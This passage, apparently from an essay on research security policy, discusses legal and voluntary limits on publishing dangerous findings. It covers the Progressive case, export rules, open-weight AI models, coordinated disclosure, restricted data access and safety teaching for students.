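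In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It relied on a law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The courts therefore never made a final ruling on whether the law could override freedom of the press.

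US export rules generally exempt published information, ordinary university courses and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A scientist who agrees to keep a result secret can lose the research exemption, and may then need a licence to send the details to a foreign colleague. The rules could therefore obstruct careful sharing with defenders abroad while leaving full publication legal. Other countries may read similar exemptions more narrowly. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised bird flu paper to *Science*. A court agreed in 2013 that he had needed one, but an appeal court set the ruling aside without deciding whether the exemption for basic research applied.

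AI makes both teaching and discovery harder to control. A ban on courses would not stop an open-weight chatbot from teaching the same material on a private computer, and models can rediscover what researchers withhold. If open-weight models stay the usual three to ten months behind, then in 2027 they could match the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses, before many organisations have replaced their encryption.

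Commercial secrecy already limits what the leading companies publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. A legal limit on papers would therefore mostly affect universities and the companies that still publish, such as DeepSeek. Commercial secrecy is a poor substitute for a security policy, because a company has the most reason to hide what would help its competitors, whether or not it is dangerous.

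### Milder measures

Delaying publication is useful when defenders can act in the meantime. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The deadline stops companies from ignoring the problem indefinitely. There is no comparable fix for a training method, so delaying its publication mainly helps if governments or companies use the time to prepare for better models.

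Warning defenders before publication can achieve more than delaying publication alone, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. The cryptography findings went to the US government, whose intelligence agencies also break other countries' encryption. Foreign banks and hospitals have to trust that the government will put repairing the weaknesses ahead of exploiting them. Telling more people would be fairer but would increase the chance of a leak.

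Researchers can also publish a result while restricting the most sensitive details. For its 2025 study of how AI-designed proteins could escape DNA screening, Microsoft left some of the data and code with a nonprofit that checks who is asking for them. This addresses the practical problem that stopped the advisory board's plan in 2012. The arrangement still depends on the nonprofit's judgement, and an expert may be able to work out the missing parts.

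Safety teaching is the easiest measure to add to a course. Students could learn how people misuse models, how to report a flaw and what to test before releasing weights. iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, already reviews its teams' projects for safety. Safety teaching won't deter someone who wants to cause harm, but it could help a well-meaning developer avoid the kind of mistaken release that the unilateralist's curse describes. There is little evidence on how much these lessons change what graduates later publish.
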